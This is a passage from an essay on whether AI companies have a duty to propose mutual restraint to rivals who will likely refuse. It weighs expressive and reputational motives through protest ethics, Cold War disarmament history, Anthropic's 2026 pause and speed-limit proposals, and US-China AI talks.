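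There may be a second reason, though. Southwood and Wiens face a similar problem with extreme poverty, which matters mainly because it makes people's lives worse. They suggest that ending it may also matter for the sake of social justice or equality, which are values we should honour. Likewise, companies that race to build dangerous systems expose billions of people to a risk they never accepted, so restraint may matter partly as a way of respecting those people.

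That is plausible, but it requires a laboratory to do more than make an offer. On this account, honouring the woman first requires taking no part in what the state does to her. Unlike her would-be rescuers, who are bystanders, the laboratory is one of the companies in the race. If racing is disrespectful to the people it endangers, the most direct way for the laboratory to respect them is to stop racing.

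The laboratory will reply that stopping alone would leave everyone less safe, and it may be right. Southwood and Wiens accept that stronger reasons can outweigh a duty of devotion. If a campaign to abolish racial discrimination entirely would get in the way of greatly reducing it, people should choose the reduction. But they think the outweighed duty still calls for responses such as regret and an explanation to those who continue to suffer discrimination. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that keeps racing for the sake of safety would owe the public an explanation. A conditional offer provides a good part of that explanation by stating the terms on which the laboratory would stop. This is probably the best expressive argument for making an offer, and it applies even if every rival is certain to refuse.

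Their example of a missed wedding suggests a further limit. A guest who has promised to attend a friend's wedding in New Zealand carelessly misses the last flight that would get him there in time. He has already betrayed his friend's trust, and he should look for a way to make amends rather than keep trying to attend. A company that helped put an agreement out of reach by competing is in some ways like this guest. It may owe the public something more useful than repeated proposals, such as paying for outside research on the risks it helped create.

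### Terms that would work if rivals were willing

Under the third condition, a practical test of an offer is whether rivals would know what to limit, by how much, from what date, and who would check if they all accepted tomorrow.

Anthropic's June offer does only moderately well, because it lacked a trigger, an adjudicator and a working method of verification. How much these gaps count against it depends on what "favourable conditions" include. If they include working verification and an agreed trigger, almost any statement of goodwill will pass. It seems more sensible to imagine that only the rivals' willingness changes. By that stricter standard, the offer needed an interim arrangement that rivals could have started at once, such as a short pause with inspectors at the largest known data centres.

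Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators was more specific. According to ABC News, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Altman could promise on the same day that OpenAI would follow suit, because it was clear what that would involve.

The proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement was harder to accept in this way. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and he compared it with Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side its deterrent. But a Chinese laboratory that wanted to comply would need to know how fast it could go, and "somewhat fast" doesn't give a number as a missile cap does.

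The wording of an offer matters as well as its terms. A laboratory that surrounds its proposal with complaints about its rivals' recklessness may be sincere, but if the complaints would put off even a rival inclined to accept, the proposal has the same fault as the poem.

### Protest without hope

A longer tradition of writing about protest asks why people should denounce a wrong they cannot stop. Hill (1991), in *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, describes a case in which the wrongdoers will not change their minds, protesting is risky, and its wider effects may be as harmful as helpful. Some people think one still cannot stand by in silence, while others, who judge acts by their probable results, think protest is then foolish. Hill thinks such protest is commendable for the values it expresses, not for the results the protester intends. An act can be commendable without being required,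 so even someone who agrees with him may deny that there is a duty to protest.

Boxill (1976), in *Self-Respect and Protest*, goes further, drawing on a dispute between Booker T. Washington and W. E. B. Du Bois, two Black American leaders at the turn of the twentieth century. Washington accepted that protest sometimes helped. But he thought that a person who could take no decisive step to end a wrong against himself should keep quiet and wait for an opportunity, because continual complaint was a servile appeal for sympathy. Du Bois answered that people who never openly voiced their outrage would eventually lose their self-respect, however hard they worked against the injustice. Boxill sides with Du Bois, arguing that people have reason to protest both to show self-respect and to know that they have it.

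Washington's advice resembles what some people now tell AI laboratories, which is to keep quiet about an international agreement until they can get one. Du Bois's answer is much less useful to a laboratory, because he was writing about people who were themselves wronged. Smith (2020) explains in *Morality of Resisting Oppression* that some theories base a victim's duty to resist on what victims owe to themselves. A laboratory isn't a victim of the AI race in this sense, and it is hard to see what its self-respect would be.

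A company's silence could be wrong for a different reason. *Silence as complicity and action as silence* (2024) holds that silence sometimes makes people complicit, and gives the example of organisations where many people know about negligence or crime and say nothing. *Protest as Democratic Communicative Resistance against Injustice* draws on the philosopher Candice Delmas, who derives a duty to protest from the general duty to support justice. For Delmas, protest can express respect for other people's dignity as well as one's own. Executives who privately think that the race endangers everyone would break such a duty by keeping quiet. But they could fulfil it without proposing anything to their rivals, for example by testifying frankly to Congress. Deriving a duty to propose terms from a duty to speak out requires something like Southwood and Wiens's third condition.

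*Futile Resistance as Protest* (Flanigan 2023) gives a more exact account of when hopeless protest is justified. On this account, protest is a way of saying no to a wrong, and it is right when it fits the wrong, as gratitude fits a kindness. It must be proportionate, address those responsible, and be adequate. A mild objection to a grave wrong is inadequate in the same way as a muttered word of thanks for a great kindness. Flanigan's *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, applies this account to the Warsaw ghetto in 1943. Its residents knew that the Nazis intended to kill them all, and they were right to fight back even though they would almost certainly die fighting.

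Few offers of restraint would meet these standards well. The laboratory would be protesting partly against its own conduct, and a few sentences on a company website are a weak response to what its own staff regard as a risk of human extinction. Flanigan considers fitting responses, including protest, more than permissible but less than obligatory, and victims may do less than the wrong deserves. Someone who protests on behalf of others has less freedom, because doing too little can let them down. A laboratory speaking for the public would be in this position.

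### The charge of moral self-indulgence

Hill mentions the suspicion that people who make hopeless protests simply want to be, or to look, morally pure. The English philosopher Bernard Williams examined this charge in the 1970s under the name of moral self-indulgence. He thought it was fair when a person cared more about his own virtue than about the people it should benefit. Such a person might see someone who needs help mainly as an occasion to be generous. But Williams didn't think the charge applied to everyone who acts on principle when acting otherwise would bring better results, since many such people aren't thinking about themselves at all.

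The duty of devotion holds up fairly well against the charge, because its second condition requires people to act for the sake of the end. A laboratory devoted to mutual restraint would be just as pleased if a rival made the offer and got the credit. Boxill's argument is more vulnerable to it, because wanting to know that one has self-respect is a concern about oneself. That concern seems entirely reasonable in people whom others treat as inferior, but much less attractive in a powerful company.

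It also matters who bears the risk of the gesture. Gardner allowed that the non-swimmer on the cliff might have a purely expressive reason to jump, but the man would risk only his own life. A laboratory's offer could harm other people, for instance if a loud demand for a full pause spoiled talks on a ban on AI-made pathogens. If the laboratory knew this and made the offer anyway, it would be putting its clear conscience ahead of other people's safety, and the charge would be fair.

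### A researcher who resigned and one who stayed

Employees also have to decide how to express their objections. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pre-training at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced his resignation on 8 September. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that he was leaving the industry. He thought their safety work was inadequate under the pressure to compete, though he didn't claim it was fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide alone to develop such systems, which is close to the argument that racing fails to respect the people it endangers.

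He gave up his Anthropic shares by resigning. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left after four months, two months before any of the shares would have vested, although he still had equity in OpenAI. He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what the pressure to race would lead to later.

Forlini (2026), a reporter at Fortune, complained that Coxon's post did not answer the most essential question, which was what people should do about the danger. This criticism seems misplaced when applied to a protest, because a person can object to a wrong and stop contributing to it without having a plan to end it. It would be much more serious if applied to an offer of restraint, which needs workable terms to really count as an offer.

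Unlike Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, chose to stay. The day after Coxon resigned, Hubinger posted that Coxon was right about what people at the company believed, and that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

Luban (2022) examines a harsher form of this choice, faced by government lawyers who serve a regime they find abhorrent. If they stay, they may become complicit and get used to wrongdoing, but staying may also be their only chance to make evil policies less evil. An AI laboratory is a far milder case, and reasonable people could choose to stay or leave. Leaving separates a person from the practice he objects to. Zheng (2020), in *#NotAllMen and #NotMyPresident*, argues that this kind of separation matters when we judge the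 individual, but much less for social change.

A company that makes a conditional offer says publicly that the situation is dangerous, but while it keeps racing, it is more like Hubinger than Coxon. The corporate equivalent of Coxon's resignation would be to stop building frontier models whatever its rivals did. So the company shouldn't expect its offer to earn the kind of respect people have for someone who gives up a fortune.

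### Whether a company can have convictions

Hubinger spoke for himself, and The Next Web noted that Anthropic had issued no corporate response to the resignation. Even if it had, a company may not be able to express a conviction. Devotion requires valuing an end, and valuing ordinarily happens in a mind. Anthropic has many employees, some of whom presumably disagree with Hubinger, and a corporate statement may be only wording that the lawyers and the communications staff could both accept.

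Yet people do treat companies as able to mean what they say. When a company apologises for an oil spill, hardly anyone thinks it feels remorse, but people still judge whether the apology is sincere by whether the company pays for the damage and changes how it operates. Similarly, even without feelings, a company could count as valuing restraint if its decisions reliably gave weight to restraint, including when this was expensive and after the people in charge had changed.

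Anthropic's record in 2026 is mixed by that standard. It dropped a unilateral safety commitment in February, and its June and November statements about a pause were inconsistent, but it also took some steps without waiting for its rivals. Together, these decisions suggest a fairly steady commitment to slower progress but not to a pause. If Amodei is right that a pause is undesirable, nobody has a duty of devotion to it, since Southwood and Wiens limit such duties to ends worth achieving.

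Someone who still doubts that companies can value anything could place the duty on the people who run them. Amodei and Altman have convictions in the ordinary sense, and each has the authority to make an offer on his company's behalf. This answers most of the doubt, but it makes the duty less stable, because a new chief executive might not share the conviction. Executives also spend other people's money when they express their convictions through a company, whereas Coxon gave up his own. That is a reason to be cautious about expensive gestures, but hardly about an offer that takes a few weeks of staff time.

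On the expressive view, a laboratory doesn't have to repeat its offer every year. Devotion to an end includes a disposition to keep acting for it even when it is hopeless, but an offer that remains open still states the laboratory's terms. The laboratory does have to make sure rivals know the offer is open, revise the terms when better methods of verification appear, and avoid implicitly withdrawing it. Amodei's November essay came close to withdrawing the June offer in this way, and Anthropic could have said whether it still stood.

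## The view that hopeless offers mainly protect reputations

An offer that shows what a laboratory cares about can also improve its reputation with investors, regulators and voters. Some critics think this explains most of what AI companies proposed in 2026, and that the offers let companies look responsible or shift blame without changing their own conduct. If the critics are right, a laboratory has no duty to make a hopeless offer, and may do harm by making one.

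### What a company gains when rivals refuse

A company with no intention of slowing down can promise to do so if every rival does, knowing that at least one will refuse and it will never have to keep its word. Customers and job applicants may trust it more for making the offer. That trust is most useful just before a share sale, or while a regulator is deciding how strictly to treat the company. If a disaster follows, the company can point out that it offered to slow down and others refused.

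A sincere laboratory would make the same announcement, so the announcement is poor evidence of sincerity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that observers think a laboratory is 50% likely to be willing to hold back. They expect willing laboratories to make such an offer 90% of the time and unwilling ones 80% of the time, because it is safe for both. After hearing the offer, they should put the chance that the laboratory is willing at:

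(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

The offer barely changes their estimate. If the laboratory instead takes a step that willing laboratories take 60% of the time and unwilling ones 10% of the time, the same calculation gives an 86% chance that it is willing.

Most people don't reason this way and may give the company too much credit. Legislators might delay a law because the industry seems to be dealing with the danger itself. That delay is part of C, the cost of making an offer, but the public bears it while the company gets the good publicity. The company is therefore a poor judge of whether its offer is worth making.

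An insincere offer of restraint is safe for a company only if refusal is nearly certain. If there is a one-in-five chance that everyone accepts, the company risks having to slow down or publicly back out. The suspicion that an offer is only protecting a reputation is therefore strongest for the same offers that are most open to the objection that they are futile. A chief executive who proposes an agreement while saying that it is out of reach invites both complaints.

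### Anthropic's share offering and the June proposal

On 1 June Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A week earlier it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Its conditional offer to slow down or pause came three days after the filing.

In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), five researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai make the most detailed case that these events were connected. Safety has long distinguished Anthropic from its competitors, and the researchers think it also raises the company's valuation. They add that evidence of danger can serve as advertising. For example, Anthropic reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as much code per quarter as in 2024, which might alarm regulators but also attract investors. In their view, Anthropic urged others to stop while offering only "a vague willingness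 to participate" itself. Five days after the proposal, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The researchers also point out that Amodei did not sign the 2023 open letter asking all laboratories to pause for six months. He later explained that the models of that time were too weak to learn much from. Even if one accepts this explanation, his company had far less to gain from a reputation for safety in 2023.

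The timing is suggestive but weak evidence. Anthropic raised money in May, filed in June and listed in November, so almost anything it published in those months would have been close to a financial event. The complaint about vagueness is much stronger, since "we expect that we would" commits the company to very little.

Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, whom Fudan University's researchers cite, wondered whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or to slow its competitors to give itself time to develop its own models. Before the June proposal, Altman had called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing". When Amodei asked on 10 June for a law that would let the government block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would again accuse him of locking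 in his company's dominance or using frightening scenarios to sell products.

The Fudan researchers' suspicion is sometimes too strong to be useful. Early in the year, Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department remove contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The government told its agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic said this could cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. The researchers treat the dispute as part of the company's "safety narrative". If they see even risking billions of dollars as brand-building, it is hard to imagine what Anthropic could do that they would accept as sincere. To be fair critics, they have to say in advance what would change their minds.

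### "Go ahead"

David Sacks had been making a version of the charge since 2025. That October, Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage.

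After Amodei's September essay, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down. They were the frontier, he wrote, so the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". But he rejected their list of requests. Constantin quotes him telling them to stop pretending the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". In a Bloomberg interview that 凤凰网 carried as *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he said that making safe products was a basic obligation and the companies seemed to be bargaining with it. He accepted the idea of audits, provided the auditors were truly independent. Zack Kass, a former OpenAI executive, also thought the AI giants wanted something like a cartel, according to Information Age's *AI giants 'want cartel-like policy', former OpenAI exec says* (2026).

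Sacks's "go ahead" is a clever reply because it takes the companies at their word. If they believe the pace is dangerous, they can slow down today without anyone's permission. But in June, Moriarty reported, he had warned that overregulation could lose the United States its lead over China. A voluntary slowdown by the two leading American laboratories would shrink that lead, just as a compulsory one would. Sacks probably didn't expect the companies to slow down, in which case he too was making an offer because he knew the other side would decline it.

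Sacks also suggested, less convincingly, that somebody had "orchestrated" Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left and accused the company of acting irresponsibly, which would be an odd way to help it before a listing.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine but still didn't want him setting the pace. Anthropic was winning the race he deplored. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a $30 trillion market. In a note to his newsletter readers, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf added that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". Delaying the IPO would not have slowed AI directly, but going public gives a company thousands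 of new owners who want growth, and someone planning to slow down might have wanted to avoid that.

These critics accuse Anthropic of wanting a cartel, which would require its competitors to accept its proposal, and of seeking reputational cover, which assumes that they will refuse. The two accusations are hard to reconcile unless the proposal has two audiences, as Amodei's September plan did. A cynic could say that Anthropic wanted American rivals to accept limits that would protect its position, and also wanted credit for an international proposal that it expected China to reject. This seems to be the critics' best case, and Anthropic's position on computer chips gives it some support.

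### Tighter chip controls on China

Three weeks before the June offer, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), which urged the US government to make it harder for Chinese laboratories to compete by closing loopholes in export controls on AI chips and stopping Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic thought that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted at once, and that people would probably look back on 2026 as "the breakaway opportunity for American AI".

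The June offer depended on other frontier developers pausing too, and those would have to include Chinese laboratories. In November Amodei again wanted the United States to seek to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he also backed three bills on chips.

A Chinese executive who read all this would see Anthropic asking him to stop while he was behind, and asking its own government to keep him behind. He might well conclude that the offer was part of the competition. Fudan University's researchers similarly feared that proposals for a pause would become "a rhetorical tool in state competition".

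Anthropic's defence, that a lead makes restraint easier, is reasonable. It argued that in a neck-and-neck race, companies would rush out models without proper testing and governments would be afraid to regulate them. Like McGuire, it also held that safety talks with China would go best when the United States had a large advantage. Negotiating with a rival while trying to stay ahead of it is not dishonest, and the superpowers did so throughout the Cold War.

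But this defence also weakens the June offer, because if China will negotiate seriously only once it has fallen well behind, Anthropic had little reason to expect it to accept in June, when American models were only several months ahead by the company's own account. Anthropic could answer the suspicion by saying which controls it would want to relax if Chinese laboratories verifiably slowed down. The Carnegie Endowment would advise against that trade, and Anthropic may agree. If so, it is offering to end the race while Chinese laboratories remain at a disadvantage, and it should expect them to see the offer that way.

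### How the companies replied

Amodei knew about the suspicion when he wrote in his September essay that Anthropic kept informing the public about AI's risks "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture". But an insincere company would also persist if the accusations did it no harm.

Jack Clark had given a more specific answer in 2025, when Sacks blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. According to The Decoder, Clark said the company did so because Congress had failed to act, and that simple rules with thresholds protecting startups could help the "entire ecosystem". Such thresholds make regulatory capture less plausible, since the law then burdens Anthropic more than a new company. But they don't help a mid-sized rival that has nearly reached the frontier,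 the kind of company Anthropic would have most reason to hold back.

Amodei's November essay answered another of Sacks's complaints, that the laboratories wanted an approval process to replace product liability. In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that complying with AI legislation should not protect a company from being sued. He also wanted federal safety rules to be a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. A company trying to avoid liability would be unlikely to ask for these things. Altman had said that OpenAI didn't need an antitrust exemption before working on safety, which makes the talk of a cartel less convincing in his case.

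Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz, who follows the company closely, thinks that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, and sometimes doesn't. This is plausibly true of most companies, which suggests judging each offer separately.

### Disarmament plans that the other side had to reject

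Governments have faced the same suspicion. In *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), the American political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee studied the disarmament proposals that the United States and the Soviet Union had made to each other since 1945. They noticed that a typical plan combined proposals with wide appeal and at least one clause, which they called the "joker", that the other side could not possibly accept. When the other side rejected the plan because of the joker, the proposer could tell the world that its rival opposed disarmament altogether.

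The best-known candidate for such an offer is the Baruch Plan. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of its existing ones. Baruch built on an earlier State Department report, adding a demand that violators always be punished and that no country be able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union relied on its veto in the Security Council because the United States could usually count on a majority in the UN.

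Five days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and settle the details of inspection afterwards. The United States, the only country that had such weapons, would have had to disarm before anyone could check whether others were building them. In December the Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan was never carried out.

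People still disagree about whether the veto clause was a joker. Dean Acheson, who had overseen the State Department report, thought the language on punishment would wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance. Baruch thought a treaty without penalties would be worthless. Both could have been right. Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb, so he might have refused the plan even without the clause. If so, Baruch's insistence on the clause did not prevent an agreement, but it did make it harder to tell who was to blame.

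A clause should count as a joker only if the proposer could do without it. By that standard, the demand for verification in Anthropic's June offer isn't a joker. It made acceptance impossible for the time being, but a pause that nobody can check would invite cheating. A demand that Chinese laboratories accept a permanent gap in computing power would be a much better candidate, because a slowdown could work without it.

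Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US arms control agency, took a broader view in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). Governments, he wrote, often negotiate for side effects, meaning results other than an agreement, such as keeping in contact, gathering intelligence, deceiving an opponent, making propaganda or influencing third parties. Some of these aims are respectable. A laboratory might make an offer to find out what its rivals would accept, or to warn the public, without expecting a deal. The critics' charge is probably fair if the laboratory would be embarrassed to admit which side effect it wants.

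A Cold War episode shows what can happen when the other side accepts an offer. In May 1955 the Soviet Union suddenly accepted much of a British and French disarmament plan that the United States had supported, including its ceilings on troop numbers. That September the American delegation placed a reservation on all its earlier positions. It had some reason to, since the Soviets had acknowledged in their proposal that inspectors could no longer find every hidden nuclear weapon. But the Americans had known this while they were still pressing their own plan, and it looked to many people as though they had never expected the Soviets to accept.

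### Mixed motives and hypocrisy

None of this shows that an offer is worthless when the company making it also benefits, just as a hospital is still useful if a minister built it to win an election. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the wish to pace the frontier may be sincere, but thinks a slower pace would also help the leading laboratories strategically. If so, that is a good reason to expect them to keep an agreement. A rival should worry more about a laboratory that would lose heavily by keeping its word and had only its conscience to bind it.

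Motives matter more on the expressive view, which holds that devotion to an end requires acting for its sake. Even on this view, a laboratory can care about both restraint and its share price. It lacks devotion only if it would drop the offer as soon as the publicity stopped.

If proposing restraint makes a company more popular, the company also can't justify staying silent by saying that the offer would hurt it too much. It can justify silence only by pointing to harm to others, such as a delayed law.

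An insincere offer may even change the company that makes it. Jon Elster, a Norwegian political theorist, wrote in the 1990s about the civilising force of hypocrisy. People who defend their interests in public usually have to appeal to some impartial principle. They look opportunistic if they abandon the principle when it stops suiting them, so they have to be consistent. And a principle that fits someone's interests perfectly convinces nobody, so they have to choose one that goes partly against their interests.

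Both pressures were visible in 2026. Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman promised the same within hours. By the end of the month, according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies, had called for similar steps across the industry. Expelling its evaluators would now embarrass either company, whatever its motives for inviting them. Amodei's refusal to seek protection from lawsuits fits Elster's second constraint, because it makes his other proposals more believable.

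An insincere promise can improve behaviour only if others can tell when it has been broken. In November Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Critics can quote that statement, but only Anthropic decides what it believes, so the commitment constrains it very little. A promise to stop if a specific test produced a specified result would constrain it much more.

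### Tests of a serious offer

In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice explained what serious negotiation involves. West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the seabed. The Court told them to negotiate with a view to reaching agreement, and not just as a formality. It held that talks aren't meaningful when a party "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". The countries didn't have to reach an agreement, but they did in 1971.

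The Court's standard for states doesn't bind companies, but it is useful here because it concerns conduct. Outsiders can see whether a chief executive ever changes his terms without knowing his motives. The critics' arguments suggest five similar tests of conduct. If a laboratory has a duty to propose restraint, an offer that fails most of these tests doesn't fulfil it.

**Terms a rival could accept.** A company that wants its offer accepted will propose terms that a rival can accept. Anthropic's June offer does poorly on this test because too many of its terms were missing. It does better by the Court's standard, since Anthropic committed to discussing the options with governments and competitors and didn't insist on any particular scheme. The September plan meets the test only in part. OpenAI could accept embedded evaluators at once, and did. The limits on the rate of progress had no numbers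 until November, when Amodei suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, which is specific enough for a rival to accept or reject. The plan for coordination with China remained a request to governments, with no terms for a Chinese laboratory to consider.

A laboratory that demands proof from others should be willing to supply it. In June Anthropic explained how rivals would have to show that they had stopped, but it didn't open its own operations to anyone. In September it opened them and asked for nothing in return. This is the clearest difference between the two offers, and a company planning to cheat would avoid such a step.

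Critics doubted that it was enough. Sacks questioned the independence of METR, the evaluator that Amodei had named as an example. Karpf objected to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have influence because a government can punish a bank that ignores them, whereas METR can only report what it finds. That is a fair criticism of embedded evaluators as regulation, but they don't need the power to punish to serve as evidence of a company's sincerity, provided they can tell the public when the company breaks its word.

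Critics shouldn't demand that a company stop completely before they believe its conditional offer, because the offer is meant to avoid stopping unconditionally. They can ask whether the company has already made a sacrifice that a bluffing company probably wouldn't make. Anthropic made no such sacrifice in June, and released two powerful models the following week.

By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed the pre-training of its next model and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve its successors. That is between about a sixth and a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommended for everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributed the gap to pressure from investors who want new models. In a harsher assessment, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*,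 Häggström (2026) supposed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the world from an AI that nobody can stop. On that assumption, the waits would delay the disaster by a total of 84 days.

Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. A defender of conditional offers will reply that if rivals carried on, only Anthropic would be delayed. But that is a better excuse for refusing to stop than for choosing 14 days instead of 60. It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. According to The Straits Times, the pause in pre-training helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, which any company would want to do. Its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. That rise could have many causes, but investors evidently weren't alarmed.

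A company that calls for restraint in public shouldn't lobby against it in private. Outsiders see only part of what companies tell officials, so any verdict is provisional. Six days after the June offer, Amodei asked for mandatory testing and for a government power to block unsafe models, which fits what Anthropic had said. OpenAI's contacts with officials also seem consistent. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that Altman had talked with the White House about building the tools to pace AI. Anthropic's September request for an antitrust waiver also matched its plan, whatever Sacks thought of it, because competitors can't easily agree on limits without one.

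Anthropic's support for tighter chip controls fits the domestic half of the September plan but is hard to reconcile with the international half. To its credit, the company hasn't hidden this lobbying, but Chinese officials will still judge the offer by it. Companies could make the test much easier to apply by publishing what they ask governments for in private meetings.

A company that wanted only publicity can let its proposal lapse once a rival has refused it, so one test of an offer is whether it stays open after refusal. President Trump dismissed the September plan within two days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he called people who wanted to slow AI down a negative force. Amodei returned in November with a more detailed version and praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents. The September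 offer has therefore passed this test so far.

The June offer is harder to judge. By November Amodei was calling a pause undesirable, but he was also proposing a slower pace that more companies and governments might accept. The Court would count such a change in his favour if he made it to win agreement. The change would look very different if Chinese laboratories later said they were ready to pause and Anthropic answered that it had never wanted to.

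## Whether agreement is really out of reach

Most people in Washington would be astonished if a Chinese laboratory announced it was ready to pause. Those who raise the futility objection think this will never happen, while their opponents think it is only unlikely. The public record can narrow this disagreement a little, because the American and Chinese presidents met three times in 2026 and their governments discussed AI over the same period.

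### The Beijing and Washington meetings

President Trump visited Beijing in May, and President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, credits the two meetings with a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, new bodies to handle trade and investment, a trade truce until 10 January 2027, and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks. Neither meeting produced a binding agreement on AI, and none of these outcomes limits what AI anyone may build.

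The United States and China agreed on communication quickly once the US proposed specific terms. On 20 September Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and suggested a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The next day Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced China's acceptance late on 25 September.

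The two governments also announced a U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) says "AI" throughout.

The November exchange would follow one held in September during trade talks led by Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). McGuire had warned that China uses safety talks to ask for American technology, and holding them inside a trade negotiation makes such requests easier. But Bessent kept chip export controls out of his proposal, and China accepted it anyway. That is only slight evidence against McGuire's warning, because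 an alert channel requires China to give up almost nothing, and Berkowitz noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using it. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described a summit without major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

### What each government wants

Xi has repeatedly asked for international cooperation on AI. In July, at a conference in Shanghai, he called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In November he told Trump that the two countries should coordinate against security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). But he has not offered to slow Chinese laboratories down. In September, China described its dialogue with the United States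 as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

A Chinese state-media commentary, carried in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, was more specific about what China hoped to discuss in November. The two sides would work on common grades of AI risk, decide what counts as a serious loss of control, and settle which incidents a government must report, how soon, and what happens if it doesn't. China also wanted other countries to have a say. Some of this would be useful for restraint, though none of it is restraint itself. If the two governments agreed on what a serious loss of control looks like, they would have settled much of the question of what should trigger a pause.

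The American position is less consistent. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). On 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Yet he also said that he and Xi agreed guardrails were a good thing (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Perhaps he favors guardrails that he and Xi arrange themselves but opposes rules written by a larger body.

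Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres.

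As far as the public record shows, neither the US nor the Chinese government has asked the other to slow down. The second step of the futility objection is that an essential rival will refuse however good the offer. For China, that is still a prediction, though people often speak as though China had already refused.

It may still be reasonable to predict that China would refuse, and the best evidence comes from nuclear weapons. Trump has wanted three-way arms reduction talks with Russia and China since his first term, and China has always declined, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. A country that is behind has an obvious reason to reject a freeze. Bessent thinks China's chipmakers are probably many years behind, so Chinese officials could raise the same objection to a freeze in AI. The objection is weaker against a limit that only the most advanced laboratories would reach,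 such as a cap on how fast AI may improve itself, because a country that is catching up would lose little by accepting it.

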